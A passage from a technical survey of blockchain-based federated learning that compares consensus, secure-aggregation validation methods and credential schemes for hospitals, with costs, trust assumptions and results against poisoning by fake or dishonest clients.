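Liu, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Proof-of-Data*, reduce the wait in another way. They observe that nodes can benefit from a partly trained model before everyone agrees on it, but rewards need a final decision. Their system therefore lets the training nodes keep training without waiting for agreement, and a small group of nodes votes only at the end of each epoch (here, a series of blocks).

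Suppose there are four training nodes and an epoch needs contributions from three. Node A finishes first and broadcasts its update. B merges A's update with its own and broadcasts the result, and C adds its update to that. The combined model now has three contributions, so the voting nodes run PBFT, lock the model and pay A, B and C. D was too slow and gets nothing for this epoch, but it can start the next epoch from the locked model.

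With only ten nodes voting, PBFT needs 180 messages per decision, compared with about 32 million if all 4,000 training nodes in the experiments voted. The nodes must still exchange their updates, and the vote tolerates at most three malicious nodes among the ten.

If the required number of contributions is too high, attackers can stall an epoch by withholding their updates, but if it is too low, honest nodes with a lot of data finish too late to count. When nodes had very unequal amounts of data, accuracy was 87%, against 92% for ordinary federated learning, and rewards became less fair. With equal amounts, both systems reached 92%. These figures need confirmation, because Liu, Zhu and Cheng say they used a network with two convolutional layers on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and such a small network would normally score far below 92%.

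In Proof-of-Data, the voting nodes calculate rewards from a statistical summary of each node's data and check that the data match the summary. They do not judge the quality of the updates, so a node could pass the check with genuine data and then send a poisoned update. Proof-of-Data therefore reduces the work of calculating rewards but does not replace validation of the updates.

### Validators need to see what secure aggregation hides

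Validators need to see individual updates to test or compare them, but secure aggregation is designed to reveal only the sum. A system that combines validation with secure aggregation must therefore run checks on the individual updates without revealing them to anyone.

Trusted hardware is the fastest way to filter out bad updates while keeping each client's update private. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) uses Secret Network, a blockchain whose smart contracts run inside a protected part of Intel processors. Clients encrypt their updates, and the contract decrypts them inside the processor, applies Krum, the trimmed mean or the median, and releases only the result. With 15 clients and 79,510 parameters, this took 2.6 to 3.5 seconds. SABLE, which computes a trimmed mean on encrypted numbers, took 1,040 seconds for a model of the same size.

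But each update in that test took up only about 19 KB, because Akram and colleagues stored two bits per parameter. The network's fees also rise with the amount of data a contract already holds. If the first update costs $x$, the fifteenth costs $15x$, and all 15 together cost $120x$. Eventually the network rejects further updates because the fee is too high. The contract's owner can add or remove clients and switch the contract off, so participants have to trust the owner as well as Intel.

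Chen, Dong and colleagues rely on secret sharing instead of special hardware. Each client reduces its update to the sign of every parameter's change and splits the signs into shares for the aggregators. The aggregators jointly find the majority sign for each parameter and count how often each client disagrees with it. Suppose the majority signs are (+, +, −, +) and the limit is three disagreements. A client with one disagreement gets a weight of 3 − 1 = 2, while a client that reversed all four signs gets a weight of zero.

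For 100 clients, 25 aggregators and a model with 273,000 parameters, the method takes two minutes and 5.8 GB of communication per round. If time and communication grow in proportion to model size, a model with 25 million parameters would need about three hours and 530 GB per round. The method also assumes that aggregators follow the protocol and misbehave only by trying to learn information they shouldn't have. Participants who want to replace a server because it might cheat would be unlikely to accept that assumption.

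The remedy that needs the least computation is for validators to vote only on the average of a round's updates, as in the scheme by Dong, Wang and colleagues. They don't need to see any individual update. Five validators, each testing on 10,000 images, would then run 50,000 evaluations instead of 600,000. But rejecting a bad average also discards the honest updates in it.

| Remedy | Cost | Whom or what participants must trust |
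|---|---|---|
| Noise on the copies that validators see, as in Biscotti | Multi-Krum fails if the noise is strong | Clients that supply noise must not collude with validators |
| Trusted hardware | About 3 seconds for 15 small updates, with rising fees | The chip maker and the contract's owner |
| Computing on encrypted updates | 1,040 seconds for 79,510 parameters | Whoever holds the decryption key |
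| Secret sharing | 2 minutes and 5.8 GB for 273,000 parameters | Aggregators that follow the protocol, few of them colluding |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, as in ZKPoT | 195 seconds per client for about 75,000 parameters | The task publisher, and a leader who sees the models |
| Testing only the sum | One test per validator | Most validators, who still cannot identify attackers |

### What replaces trust in the server

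Without the server, participants must still trust several other things. More than half of the validators must be honest, or more than two thirds under PBFT. If influence depends on stake, honest participants must hold most of the stake. The test data must cover the cases that matter. Participants also depend on the people who maintain the software, as the dispute over control of Bittensor showed.

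Counts of clients and validators are meaningless if one party can register as often as it likes. Stake prevents this among validators, as in Biscotti, but it does not protect a median that counts every client's update equally. An attacker who wants 15 places in AuditFL must lock 15 deposits, but gets them all back if the files have the right format. Cai and colleagues add that some systems use simpler consensus protocols for speed, which lets an attacker use false identities to interfere with the choice of leader.

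Hospitals have a more direct solution, because public authorities already license them. In the design by Tertulino and colleagues, a licensing board or similar authority signs a credential for each hospital's cryptographic key. A smart contract accepts the hash of an update only from a hospital with a valid credential, and the aggregator ignores any update without an accepted hash.

They tested this on 546,028 hospital admissions, which they divided among ten simulated hospitals to train a model that predicts death in hospital. From the tenth round, fake clients joined and trained on real records with reversed labels. In a separate test without fake clients, the largest one or two hospitals reversed their own labels. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

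| | 5 fake clients | 10 fake clients | 1 dishonest hospital | 2 dishonest hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 | – | – |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 | – | – |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 | – | – |
| Credentials, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Credentials, then median | – | – | 0.894 | 0.893 |

The median and Krum withstood five fake clients among 15 but failed when half the clients were fake. Credentials excluded fake clients regardless of what they sent, but could not stop a licensed hospital from poisoning its own update. Combining credentials with the median dealt with both problems. When Tertulino and colleagues tested that combination against fake clients sending random numbers, its score stayed at 0.893 even with 15 fake clients.

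They also tried FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. It kept working against ten fake clients with reversed labels. But when five fake clients sent random updates, each with its own noise, their updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals. FoolsGold eventually gave the fake clients all the weight, and the score fell to 0.464.

The credentials work by design, since the contract rejects anyone without one. They depend on the issuing authority being honest, because certifying invented hospitals would make the attack possible again. The ledger would show which credentials the authority had approved, but someone would still have to notice that the hospitals did not exist.

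### When a signed log or a replicated server is enough

The same authority could issue ordinary digital certificates, and a server could check them when hospitals connect. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this would exclude fake clients just as well, with negligible overhead. The ledger changes who enforces the rule and who can check the record. With certificates, hospitals depend on the server's operator to apply the rule and log honestly.

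A known consortium does not need a blockchain to make those logs much harder to falsify. Each hospital signs the hash of its update, and the server adds the signed hash to a list in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, as in a blockchain. The server then signs the latest hash and sends it to all the hospitals, which compare what they received. If the server has shown two hospitals different lists, its signatures prove it. A hospital that can obtain the updates can also recompute the median, provided everyone does the arithmetic the same way. The hashes for 12 clients and 100 rounds take up about as much space as a small photograph.

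A signed log reveals cheating afterwards, but it doesn't keep training going if the server breaks down or rejects a hospital's updates. The consortium can guard against this by replicating the server. Four hospitals running PBFT can tolerate one that fails or cheats, and they need no currency, stake or public network. Private blockchain software such as Hyperledger Fabric offers a similar system ready-made. It has no gas fees, but the members have to run the machines. If all the members accept one operator, they don't need to replicate the server.

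A public chain is easier to justify when strangers can join, payments are involved and no operator is acceptable to everyone. A smart contract can handle the deposits and payments, and several aggregators can use the same list of admitted clients. AuditFL shows that training, scoring and aggregation can stay off the chain. This keeps fees manageable, but participants must trust or audit whoever does that work.
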